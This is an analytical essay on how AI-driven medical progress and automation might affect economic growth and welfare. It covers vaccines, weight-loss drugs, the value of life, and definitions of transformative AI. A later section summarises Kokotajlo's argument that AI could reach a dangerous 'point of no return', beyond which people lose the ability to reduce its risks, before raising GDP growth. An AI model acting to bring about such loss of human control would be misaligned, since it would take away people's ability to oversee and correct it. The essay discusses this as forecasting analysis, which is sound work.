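When a disease is holding back the whole economy, a medical product can affect output by much more than the value of its sales. In 2020 Covid-19 closed workplaces, schools and borders, and world output fell by about 3 per cent. In 2021 Pfizer sold $36.8 billion of its vaccine and Moderna sold $17.7 billion, together less than 0.06 per cent of world GDP, yet output grew by about 6 per cent that year.

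Vaccines did not cause all of that growth. The US economy had recovered most of its lost output by the end of 2020, when very few people had received a dose. Businesses had learned to operate during the pandemic, and governments had spent heavily to support incomes. No otherwise identical country went without vaccines in 2021, so estimates of their contribution depend on assumptions about how long restrictions and fear of infection would have lasted without them.

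In May 2021, economists at the International Monetary Fund proposed spending $50 billion on faster vaccination around the world, along with testing and treatment. They calculated that ending the pandemic sooner would add about $9 trillion to world output by 2025. That is 180 times the cost, and about 1.7 per cent of world output from 2021 to 2025. Even if the estimate was several times too high, the gain was much larger than vaccine sales.

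Hulten's theorem applies to small improvements in goods that people already buy, so it does not predict this result. In 2020 nobody could buy a Covid-19 vaccine, and its absence acted like the loss of an essential input. But a product that removes such a constraint can restore only the output that the constraint was preventing. Once people had gone back to work, a better vaccine could add little more output, and Pfizer's sales of its vaccine fell to $5.4 billion in 2024.

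Routine vaccination is much harder to assess. *The broader economic impact of vaccination*, a 2015 review, found no studies that directly measured vaccination's long-term effect on national income.

Faster drug design would have helped only slightly in 2020. Moderna finalised its vaccine design within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January, but US regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of the intervening time. To shorten the next pandemic by much, AI would have to speed up those steps or help scientists prepare vaccines in advance.

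### Weight-loss drugs and work

Weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy could raise output in normal times, because obesity is common among people of working age and contributes to diabetes, heart disease and joint pain. In 2024 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that the drugs would raise US GDP by 0.4 per cent if 30 million Americans took them, and by 1 per cent if 60 million did.

The lower figure is easy to reproduce. If 20 million of the country's roughly 165 million workers took the drugs and each produced 3 per cent more as a result, total output would rise by 0.36 per cent. Spread over ten years, that increase would add less than 0.04 percentage points a year to growth.

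The 3 per cent is the uncertain part. People with obesity are less likely to work and take more sick leave, but some of that difference comes from poverty, other illnesses and discrimination by employers, and losing weight may not reverse it. Clinical trials of the drugs have mainly measured weight and disease. In 2024 Eli Lilly announced a five-year study of its competing drug, tirzepatide, in Greater Manchester. The study, with up to 3,000 participants, would also record employment and sick days.

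### Novo Nordisk and the Danish economy

In Denmark, making these drugs has already had a much larger effect on GDP than taking them is likely to have. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Wegovy and the diabetes drug Ozempic, had sales of about 290 billion kroner in 2024, equal to roughly a tenth of Danish GDP but only 0.04 per cent of world GDP.

The Danish economy grew 3.5 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 2.2 per cent between 2010 and 2025. The IMF's *Denmark* (2026) forecast growth of 3.7 per cent for 2026. It named pharmaceutical exports as an important cause of the growth and said the rest of the economy was growing more moderately. Danish GDP in the first three quarters of 2026 was 4.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to B.T.'s *Dansk økonomi voksede fortsat i tredje kvartal* (2026).

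The sales-share rule predicts this. If an industry makes up 5 per cent of a country's GDP and its output rises by half, GDP rises by about 2.5 per cent. The same increase in output would hardly change GDP in the United States, where the company's industry makes up a much smaller share of the economy.

Much of the growth takes place outside Denmark. Danish GDP can include drugs that foreign factories make for Novo Nordisk, because the Danish company owns the goods. In *U.S. demand for Novo Nordisk's weight loss drugs is so huge*, Pringle (2026) quotes the governor of Denmark's central bank as saying that this production uses Danish labour and capital only to a limited extent. An economist at AL Sydbank told B.T. that most consumers and businesses did not feel the economy was growing as fast as the GDP figures indicated.

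Falling prices also make real GDP a poor measure of what Danes gain. Under an agreement with the US government, Novo Nordisk cut the prices of some weight-loss and diabetes drugs by up to 30 per cent and gained access to more patients through public insurance. Suppose a company exports 100 packs at $100 each, then 150 packs at $70 a year later. Real output rises by 50 per cent, but revenue rises only from $10,000 to $10,500. If import prices stay the same, the country's earnings from these exports buy just 5 per cent more imports. Much of the benefit goes to the American patients and insurers who pay less. In the third quarter of 2026, Novo Nordisk's obesity sales rose 22 per cent while its net profit fell 16 per cent, according to dpa-AFX's *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026).

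Relying on one company also makes growth hard to forecast. In September 2025 the central bank cut its growth forecast for that year from 3.6 to 2 per cent, partly because the drug industry's prospects had weakened (Bloomberg, *Danish Central Bank Cuts Outlook Amid Novo Troubles, Tariffs*, 2025). The IMF put growth that year at 3.5 per cent. A year later the bank raised its forecast for 2026 from 1.8 to 4 per cent. Pringle attributes the change mainly to Novo Nordisk, but the bank also cited stronger growth in the rest of the economy and revisions to earlier data.

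The IMF expects Danish growth to slow to about 2 per cent in 2027 and 1.5 per cent a year by 2030. Drug exports can stay at their new, higher level without adding further to growth.

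## How much longer and healthier lives are worth

The main benefit of a longer life goes to the person who lives it. National accounts include what that person produces and buys in the extra years, but not the value of being alive. Economists estimate this value from the choices people make between money and small risks of death.

### The price of a small risk

People usually want higher pay for dangerous work. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) gives an example in which workers accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year in return for an extra $500 a year. If 10,000 workers take this risk, on average one more of them dies each year, and together they receive an extra $5 million. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life (VSL). They also estimate it from what people pay for products that make fatal injuries less likely. The US Department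 of Transportation's latest figure is $13.7 million.

The name is misleading, because hardly anyone would accept $13.7 million for certain death. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* proposes that economists refer instead to people's "willingness to swap" other goods for a slightly lower risk of sudden death.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) divides a value of a statistical life of $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 for each year of life. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

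A year can be worth so much more than its cost because the last dollars people spend matter less to them than the first. If u(c) is a person's wellbeing in a year when they consume c, and u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar, the value of the year in dollars is

v = u(c) / u′(c).

Murphy and Topel reach a similar figure by adding up the components of a year's value. For a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 a year, they value working hours and free time together at $120,000. They estimate that each dollar of this brings a further $2.11 of consumer surplus, so a year of his life is worth $373,000, again about six times what he earns and spends. The surplus is hard to estimate, and the other assumptions they consider give values from $169,000 to $731,000.

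### Converting years into consumption

To compare longer lives with economic growth, economists ask how much more people would have to consume over their existing lifespans to be equally well off. Suppose someone has L years left and consumes c in each of them. Living ΔL years longer adds ΔL × u(c) to lifetime wellbeing. Raising consumption by a small fraction λ in each of the original years adds L × u′(c) × c × λ. If the two gains are equal, then

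λ = (v/c) × (ΔL/L).

Suppose that a year of life is worth three times yearly consumption, half of Jones's figure, and that medicine adds five years to the 40 a typical person has left. The gain is 3 × 5/40, equivalent to 37.5 per cent more consumption every year for life. A tenfold productivity improvement in a sector with 2 per cent of spending adds about 2 to 5 per cent to output if the elasticity of substitution is between 0 and 1, so the longer lives are worth roughly 8 to 20 times as much. If the gain came over 20 years, it would be worth about as much as an extra 1.6 percentage points of consumption growth a year.

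A treatment that adds years of life is a new product, and most of its value is consumer surplus, so a sector's sales do not limit this gain. If a year of life is worth $120,000, five more years are worth $600,000. By comparison, Americans spend about $1,400 each a year on retail prescription drugs, or about $55,000 over 40 years.

But five years is a large gain to expect from medicine. Murphy and Topel calculate that half a century of progress against heart disease and stroke added 4.7 years to American men's life expectancy and 5.1 years to women's. A single drug usually does far less for the population as a whole. Sovaldi, the hepatitis C drug discussed earlier, gave each patient about 1.1 more healthy years than the treatment it replaced. If 1 per cent of the population needs such a drug, the average gain is about four healthy days per person, equivalent to less than 0.1 per cent more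 consumption.

### Past gains in the United States

Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. Murphy and Topel valued this increase using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6.3 million and a value for each year of life that peaks around age 50 and falls by more than half by age 80. They found that the gains since 1900 were worth over $1.2 million to the average American alive in 2000.

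They checked the result with a hypothetical choice. A 30-year-old man can either keep his present life or receive $1 million and the life expectancy of a 30-year-old in 1900, which was 11.3 years shorter. By their estimates, he should find the two options about equally good. A man who would immediately refuse the money values the years more highly than they estimated.

William Nordhaus had asked a similar question in *The Health of Nations* (2003): would people rather have only the improvements in health since 1950 or only the improvements in material living standards? He estimated that the two were worth about the same.

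Health and output improved at different times, however. In the 1960s US GDP per person grew rapidly, but the fall in death rates was worth about $2,400 per person a year, or 12 per cent of GDP. In the 1970s economic growth was slow, but the gains in survival were worth about $12,800 per person a year, or 51 per cent of GDP. A country can therefore make large gains in health during a decade of slow economic growth. The gains in both decades came from ordinary medical progress, without AI.

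Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion, including benefits to future generations. The lifetime cost of health care rose by $35 trillion over the same period, leaving a net gain of about $61 trillion. But for women over 65, the extra years were worth less than the extra spending, and in the 1990s this was true for women and girls of every age except newborns.

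Those comparisons leave out improvements in the quality of life, which may have been worth even more than the added years. Murphy and Topel observed that a 55-year-old man in 2000 had the same risk of dying as a 49-year-old in 1970, and assumed that he was also as healthy as the younger man had been. On that assumption, better health was worth up to $1 million to men in their late forties, about twice the highest value they found for longer life. But death rates can fall without people feeling any younger, for instance if there are fewer accidents.

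Another difficulty is that some people live longer by giving up things they enjoy. If smokers quit after learning that cigarettes are dangerous, the value of their extra years overstates what they gain. Murphy and Topel estimate that the net benefit in that case is about half the value of the better health. A drug that prevents heart attacks does not require the same sacrifice.

They estimated that a permanent 1 per cent reduction in deaths from cancer would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. A $100 billion research programme with a one in five chance of achieving the 1 per cent reduction would roughly break even. These figures do not deduct the cost of treating patients.

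### Slowing ageing

Progress against one disease makes progress against others more valuable. For example, someone who survives a heart attack at 70 may need cancer treatment at 75. Murphy and Topel found that the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further medical progress by 18 per cent.

A treatment that slowed ageing would reduce many diseases at once. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *All's well that ages well*, used US data to compare the value of longer lives, healthier lives and slower ageing. They found that shortening the period of illness at the end of life was worth more than adding years, although each improvement in health was worth less than the one before. Slower ageing was especially valuable because it made lives both longer and healthier. They valued a slowdown that raised life expectancy by one year at $38 trillion, and one that raised it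 by ten years at $367 trillion. The value per year hardly falls over that range, because better health makes the extra years more worth having.

Dollar totals like these depend on population size and on how the model treats future years, and Medical Xpress' *Targeting aging could reap huge financial rewards* (2021) notes that the result is highly sensitive to the inputs. A share of GDP is easier to interpret. A later study by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy is worth about 4 to 5 per cent of GDP a year across a range of countries. The simple formula gives 3.8 to 7.6 per cent of consumption for one extra year, if a year of life is worth three to six times consumption and people discount the future at 3 per cent a year.

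### Why richer people put more value on time

Robert Hall and Charles Jones explained in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) why countries spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer. As Coey (2026) describes their argument, people benefit less and less from consuming more in a given year, but an additional year of life does not lose its value in the same way. Hall and Jones projected that the optimal health share of US spending would probably exceed 30 per cent by the middle of this century. Coey expects people in an economy with highly capable AI to spend much of their income on living longer.

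The size of this effect depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing in a single year has an upper limit. In Jones's model, doubling everyone's consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 6.7 times consumption when γ is 1, and from 6 to 13 times when γ is 2.

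Jones uses the model to calculate how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Better outcomes justify larger risks, so the acceptable risk can be used to compare the value of faster growth with that of better health. The next table shows the acceptable risks for a society where, without AI, consumption would grow 2 per cent a year and the death rate would be 1 per cent. The third row, which Jones does not report, applies the same formula to a fall in mortality without faster growth.

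| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Death rate halved, growth unchanged | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Death rate halved and growth of 10% a year | 57% | 29% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite consumption. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that people "need more years of life to enjoy already high living standards". When γ is close to 1, faster growth is worth more than lower mortality. Jones prefers the higher values of γ, partly because a value of 1 or below implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction to obtain infinite consumption.

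The assumed health gain is a halving of the death rate, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones expects that gain to come from AI powerful enough to raise growth to 10 per cent. A tool that only finds drug candidates faster would raise life expectancy and growth far less.

Conversable Economist, discussing Jones's 2026 essay on AI and the economy, says AI-based research might give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life. If so, its effects on health could matter more for wellbeing than its effect on growth. Neither Jones's growth simulations nor current clinical results can confirm this possibility.

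### Comparisons between countries and over time

*Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow 2010, final version 2016) uses the same method to combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one measure of wellbeing for each country. For example, a country might consume 20 per cent less per person than the United States but have a life expectancy of 83 instead of 79. If a year of life is worth three times a year's consumption, the four extra years are worth about 15 per cent of consumption, and the country is only about 8 per cent behind.

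Western Europe comes much closer to the United States on Jones and Klenow's welfare measure than in GDP per person, while many developing countries fall further behind. Of the factors they added, mortality made the most difference. The measure treats each year's death rates as permanent, which they warn makes it poor at capturing periods of transition. If new drugs were about to reduce mortality, the measure would not show the gain until death rates fell.

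Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use changes in the VSL to measure wellbeing over time. The VSL is lifetime wellbeing divided by the benefit of one more dollar, so multiplying it by that benefit gives lifetime wellbeing. Nobody can observe the benefit of a dollar directly, but interest rates indicate how fast it changes. If people are content to save at 5 per cent interest when they discount the future at 1 per cent, they must expect a dollar to matter about 4 per cent less to them each year. This leads to

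growth of lifetime wellbeing = growth of the VSL + discount rate − interest rate.

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, Trammell and Jones put these at 6.0, 1 and 4.7 per cent a year. Lifetime wellbeing therefore grew 2.3 per cent a year, or about sevenfold. If the VSL grew only as fast as income, the increase was about fivefold. The usual method, which converts consumption growth into wellbeing at a fixed rate of diminishing returns, implies that wellbeing only doubled. Trammell and Jones think the difference may come from new and better products, which give people more to enjoy than larger quantities of the old ones would.

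They illustrate this with an economy that at first produces only food, with productivity rising 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, for which productivity rises 1 per cent a year. The Baumol effect gradually slows GDP growth from 5 towards 1 per cent. Real GDP is eventually far lower than if nobody had invented the quartet, although people are better off with it.

The historical estimate is fragile. If the right interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the main estimate, it has fallen by 0.5 per cent a year since 1980, though Americans became richer and lived longer over that period. The most likely explanation for this fall is a problem with the data, because Trammell and Jones combine one study's VSL estimates for 1940 to 1980 with a government figure for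 2024.

### Scaling up from small risks

Knowing that workers accept $500 to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of death tells us little about how they would value five more years of life. The formula assumes that the value of time rises in proportion to the amount gained, and that another dollar is always worth the same. If a dollar is worth less to people as they become richer, the answer changes and also depends on how economists ask the question.

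In the example with five extra years, people would need 45 per cent more consumption over their original 40 years to be as well off as with the extra time if γ is 1, and 60 per cent more if γ is 2. If they had to pay for the extra years themselves, they would give up at most 28 per cent of their consumption if γ is 1, and 25 per cent if γ is 2. The figure of 37.5 per cent lies between what they would need and what they would give up. If γ is 2, no increase in consumption would match a gain of more than about 13 years.

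Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. Trammell and Jones report that the VSL rises by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. The US figure of $13.7 million would therefore imply a VSL of between $0.4 million and $2.7 million in a country with a tenth of US income. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) reports that most countries have no reliable estimates of their own.

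Adding up these dollar values across countries would favour drugs for rich patients over drugs that save many more poor ones. Expressing each gain as a percentage of the person's own consumption reduces the problem. Health economists often count quality-adjusted life years instead of dollars, so that a healthy year counts the same for everyone. Broughel, in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, sees conceptual problems in using willingness to pay to value anything that has no market.

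### The example under less favourable assumptions

The extra five years come at the end of life, four decades away for the typical person in the example. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, the gain falls from 37.5 to 18 per cent. This may exaggerate the effect of discounting, because if a person's VSL stays the same while their later years count for less, each earlier year must be worth more than three times consumption. Allowing for this raises the gain to 31 per cent.

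People may also spend the extra years in poor health. Patients do not seem to value their time less for this reason, although an outside observer might count such a year as 70 per cent of a healthy one. Murphy and Topel cite advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency, who found no published studies in which people with chronic illnesses or physical limitations were willing to pay less than healthy people to live longer.

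Longer retirements also cost money. If people retire at the same age as before, the same lifetime income has to cover 45 years instead of 40. The net value of each extra year is therefore its value minus the cost of what the person consumes in it.

Finally, some people will not get the treatment because they cannot afford it or live far from a clinic, and others will die while researchers are still testing it. A 15-year delay would hardly affect a healthy 40-year-old, whose extra years would come in old age, but most people now in their eighties would die before the treatment arrived.

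The table adds these assumptions one at a time, for two values of a year of life.

| Assumption added | Year worth 3 times consumption | Year worth 6 times consumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 75% |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| Poor health reduces the value of each extra year by 30% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| People do not work in the extra years | 6.6% | 19.2% |
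| Only 60% of people can get the treatment | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| A fifth of those people die before it arrives | 3.2% | 9.2% |

With every unfavourable assumption and the lower value of a year, the average gain is 3.2 per cent, no more than a tenfold productivity improvement in a 2 per cent sector might add to output. With the higher value, which is closer to what US estimates of the VSL imply, the gain is two to five times that addition to output. If people worked long enough to pay for their extra years, the average gain would be 6.0 per cent with the lower value and 12.1 per cent with the higher. Universal access would then raise these figures to 10 and 20 per cent.

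## AI milestones defined by economic growth

Medical progress worth 10 per cent of everyone's consumption would meet some definitions of transformative AI and fall far short of others. The definitions differ partly because they were written for different purposes, such as choosing what to fund, forecasting when AI will become transformative or settling an argument about how suddenly it will change the world.

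### Definitions with and without a growth rate

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This is one of the earliest definitions, and it doesn't specify a growth rate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, had this kind of AI in mind when it made the risks of AI a priority.

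Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three conditions, any one of which is enough:

- AI can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- AI can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- An AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main cause of such a change.

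He deliberately allowed for narrow systems, such as AI that speeds up progress in particular, highly important areas of science but is limited in others. A tool that led to treatments doubling the length of healthy life could therefore qualify even if GDP growth never rose above 3 per cent.

People could argue for years about whether AI had met such a definition. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, finds it far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser tried to convey the scale of that revolution by charting six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the world wars or the Scientific Revolution.

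Another of Karnofsky's examples is AI that speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. This example is awkward because Muehlhauser's six measures showed little sign of that revolution in the seventeenth century.

Later definitions specify numerical growth rates. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Davidson called growth above 30 per cent a year "explosive growth" and judged it plausible but far from certain that this would happen by 2100.

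Under Cotra's definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the software would have to cause a tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. If laws kept a capable system out of hospitals and building sites, it would still count, but nobody could confirm this from GDP statistics.

Growth rates also appear in definitions of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries and a fast one as lasting minutes to days, but the criteria for when a takeoff has happened are usually vague. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

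| Milestone | Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| World economy since 1900 | about 3% | 23 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | above 30% | under 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Even "slow" takeoff therefore means growth faster than China achieved in its best years, and for the whole world at once.

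### Turning a definition into a forecasting question

Forecasters need a more exact rule than "growth above 30 per cent" if their predictions are to be scored, because several details can change whether growth counts as meeting it.

The first choice in defining a growth milestone is what to compare output with. If a war or pandemic cut output from 100 to 75 and it recovered fully the next year, growth in the recovery year would be 33 per cent. Comparing output with its previous peak avoids counting this recovery towards the milestone.

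The choice of prices can matter just as much. At 1970 prices, Whelan's figure for US growth in 1998 is already above Davidson's threshold, so a question should specify chain-weighted output.

A milestone defined by economic growth should also specify which release of the data counts. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported the government's first estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 3.4 per cent. Less than a month later, Axios reported a revised figure of 4.3 per cent. Whether growth had passed a 4 per cent threshold would therefore have depended on which estimate was used.

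Most well-known definitions sensibly refer to world output, since a single country's GDP can jump for reasons unrelated to AI. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022 because of new offshore oil fields. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved their intellectual property there.

Finally, a growth milestone depends on how long the growth must last. A single year of 30 per cent growth makes output 1.3 times as large, while a decade of it makes output almost 14 times as large. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, defines "explosive" growth as a multiple of the past century's growth rate that lasts at least ten years. This definition excludes one-time gains, but nobody can confirm that the milestone has been met until a decade after the acceleration begins.

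### What 30 per cent growth requires of one sector

A scientific tool that improves only a small sector has almost no chance of meeting any of these growth thresholds. Suppose a sector accounts for 2 per cent of GDP, the rest of the economy stands still, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, so that the sector's share stays constant. For the economy to grow 30 per cent in a year, the logarithm of the sector's productivity has to rise by

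ln 1.3 / 0.02 = 13.1.

Productivity therefore has to rise about 500,000-fold within the year, or about 110,000-fold if the rest of the economy contributes its usual growth of 3 per cent. Ten such years in a row, without that contribution, would require productivity to rise about 10⁵⁷-fold.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the sector could never produce enough growth to reach the milestone, because even infinite productivity would raise output by only 4.1 per cent. The table uses the earlier formula to show how much productivity in sectors of different sizes would have to rise in one year to reach it.

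| Sector's share of spending | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | impossible | 500,000-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | impossible | 14-fold | 4-fold |
| 18% (all US health care) | 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold |

The 16-fold figure requires buyers to move a quarter of all their spending to the sector within a year, which makes it harder to achieve than it looks. For medicines, patients would have to want that many more drugs, and companies would have to test and make them. The formula also assumes that workers can change jobs immediately, so every figure in the table is too optimistic for a single year.

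In the bottom row, where half the economy is improving, productivity has to rise by only 60 to 80 per cent, whichever elasticity is right. Growth-based milestones therefore mainly test how broadly AI can do the economy's work. A narrow tool could meet one only by causing improvements in many other sectors.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that growth is also a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He is most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that point and faster growth, but he sees no reason to expect the two to arrive together, because they may depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow.

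AI could become dangerous before it speeds up economic growth, partly because of cost. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single AI that was brilliant at strategy. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many ordinary jobs for less than people charge, and companies then have to design products and build factories. Kokotajlo also describes rival powers that keep their best technology off the market, and research tools that improve so quickly that something dangerous exists before earlier inventions have had time to raise growth.

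As a historical precedent, Kokotajlo points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and estimates of world output in 1700 are very rough. But the argument requires only that some important abilities could arrive before the ones that raise growth.

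An AI system could also bring large benefits without being able to do most kinds of work. To find cures for most cancers, it would have to understand tumours, but it would not have to repair roofs or look after children, and most of the economy consists of work like that.

Politics could widen the gap between AI capability and economic growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the possibility that governments will stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Very capable tools could then exist without making most people richer, and Christiano's test would not show how advanced AI had become.

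Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give people a warning, whether many different AI systems and developers exist, whether people are widely alarmed, and whether the world is already changing in strange ways. He admits these conditions are imprecise.

### The case for growth measures

The usual reply is that world output is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo answers that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. This is sensible advice for someone deciding what to prepare for, but it is less helpful to two people who want to settle a bet, because they could disagree about whether the world had become strange enough.

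GDP has other advantages as a milestone. Government statisticians publish it on a fixed schedule, and few of them have any stake in AI. A company can train a model to do well on a test, but it cannot make world output grow 30 per cent without an enormous increase in the goods and services people buy. Sustained growth at that rate would be strong evidence that AI could do most kinds of work, including physical work.

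A growth-based definition also lets forecasters use a long historical record. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Another tenfold increase would fit that pattern. But income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2 per cent a year for roughly 150 years. In a survey of experts that Davidson cites, every respondent was at least 90 per cent confident that growth per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. However, the survey did not mention advanced AI and included no questions about explosive growth.

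Defenders of GDP also argue that growth should speed up at least a little before a catastrophe, because there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause one. Kokotajlo replies that growth speeds up only when AI automates an unusually large share of human tasks. If that share is 30 per cent, he thinks that by the time AI reaches it, AI could also do the tasks that a catastrophe requires.

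He is right that slow growth would be weak evidence of safety, and it would be equally weak evidence that AI had done little for science. But this doesn't count against using very fast growth as evidence of broadly capable AI. Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* avoids some of the confusion by separating takeoff in AI's capabilities from takeoff in its impact, which can differ between parts of the economy.

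### Growth that comes from building data centres

GDP growth can also make AI look more useful than it is. When a company builds a data centre, the spending counts as investment straight away, whether or not the AI that runs there ever helps anyone.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). He cautioned that growth would not have been close to zero without the investment boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

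A year later, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the data-centre construction boom had affected the economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment had exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. He assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US output. He estimated that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026.

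The accompanying rise in share prices encouraged people to spend more, and Furman estimates that the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year since the boom began in mid-2024. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

Other investment has fallen at the same time. Spending on non-residential construction, excluding data centres and power projects, fell 13 per cent over the past year after adjusting for costs. Rainey reports that in the third quarter, home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent, while investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent.

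In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the share price gains disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. This could happen in a year when AI improved enormously. The imports matter less for world output, because the chips count as production in the countries that make them. But total US spending on data centres and their equipment, about $840 billion a year, is less than 1 per cent of world output.

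Much larger booms have happened without any comparable advance in technology. US output rose by more than 60 per cent between 1940 and 1943, close to the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling, as factories made weapons and millions of unemployed people found work.

Productivity is a better measure of AI's benefits, but it shows only modest signs of them. US output per hour grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree that the effect has been small so far. They attribute the recent improvement in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative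 AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts published since March 2023. The lowest is 0.07 percentage points a year, from Acemoglu, and the highest is 30, from an Epoch AI model. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) estimates that the gap between forecasts like these would be worth nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

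The figures are not strictly comparable. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity, Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points is for labour productivity, and the two highest are rates of total growth rather than additions to it. But correcting for these differences would hardly narrow the range.

Twelve of the 14 forecasts are no higher than 2.8 points, and the other two are 18 and 30. The lower 12 mostly estimate how much AI will help with work that people already do, while the two highest assume that AI will eventually do nearly all of it. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 18 per cent by assuming full automation within 20 years.

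Epoch AI's GATE model can produce growth above 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of useful tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, say Epoch built it to bridge the gap between economists and people who work on AI. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

People who assume the same level of automation can still disagree about growth. Both participants in the Asterisk debate considered a world in which AI does the vast majority of today's human tasks. One put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent and the other at 10 to 20 per cent.

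Recent survey answers are much closer to the lower group of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, which ended in February 2026, of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US growth of only 2.5 per cent. For comparison, the paper gives typical baseline forecasts of 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

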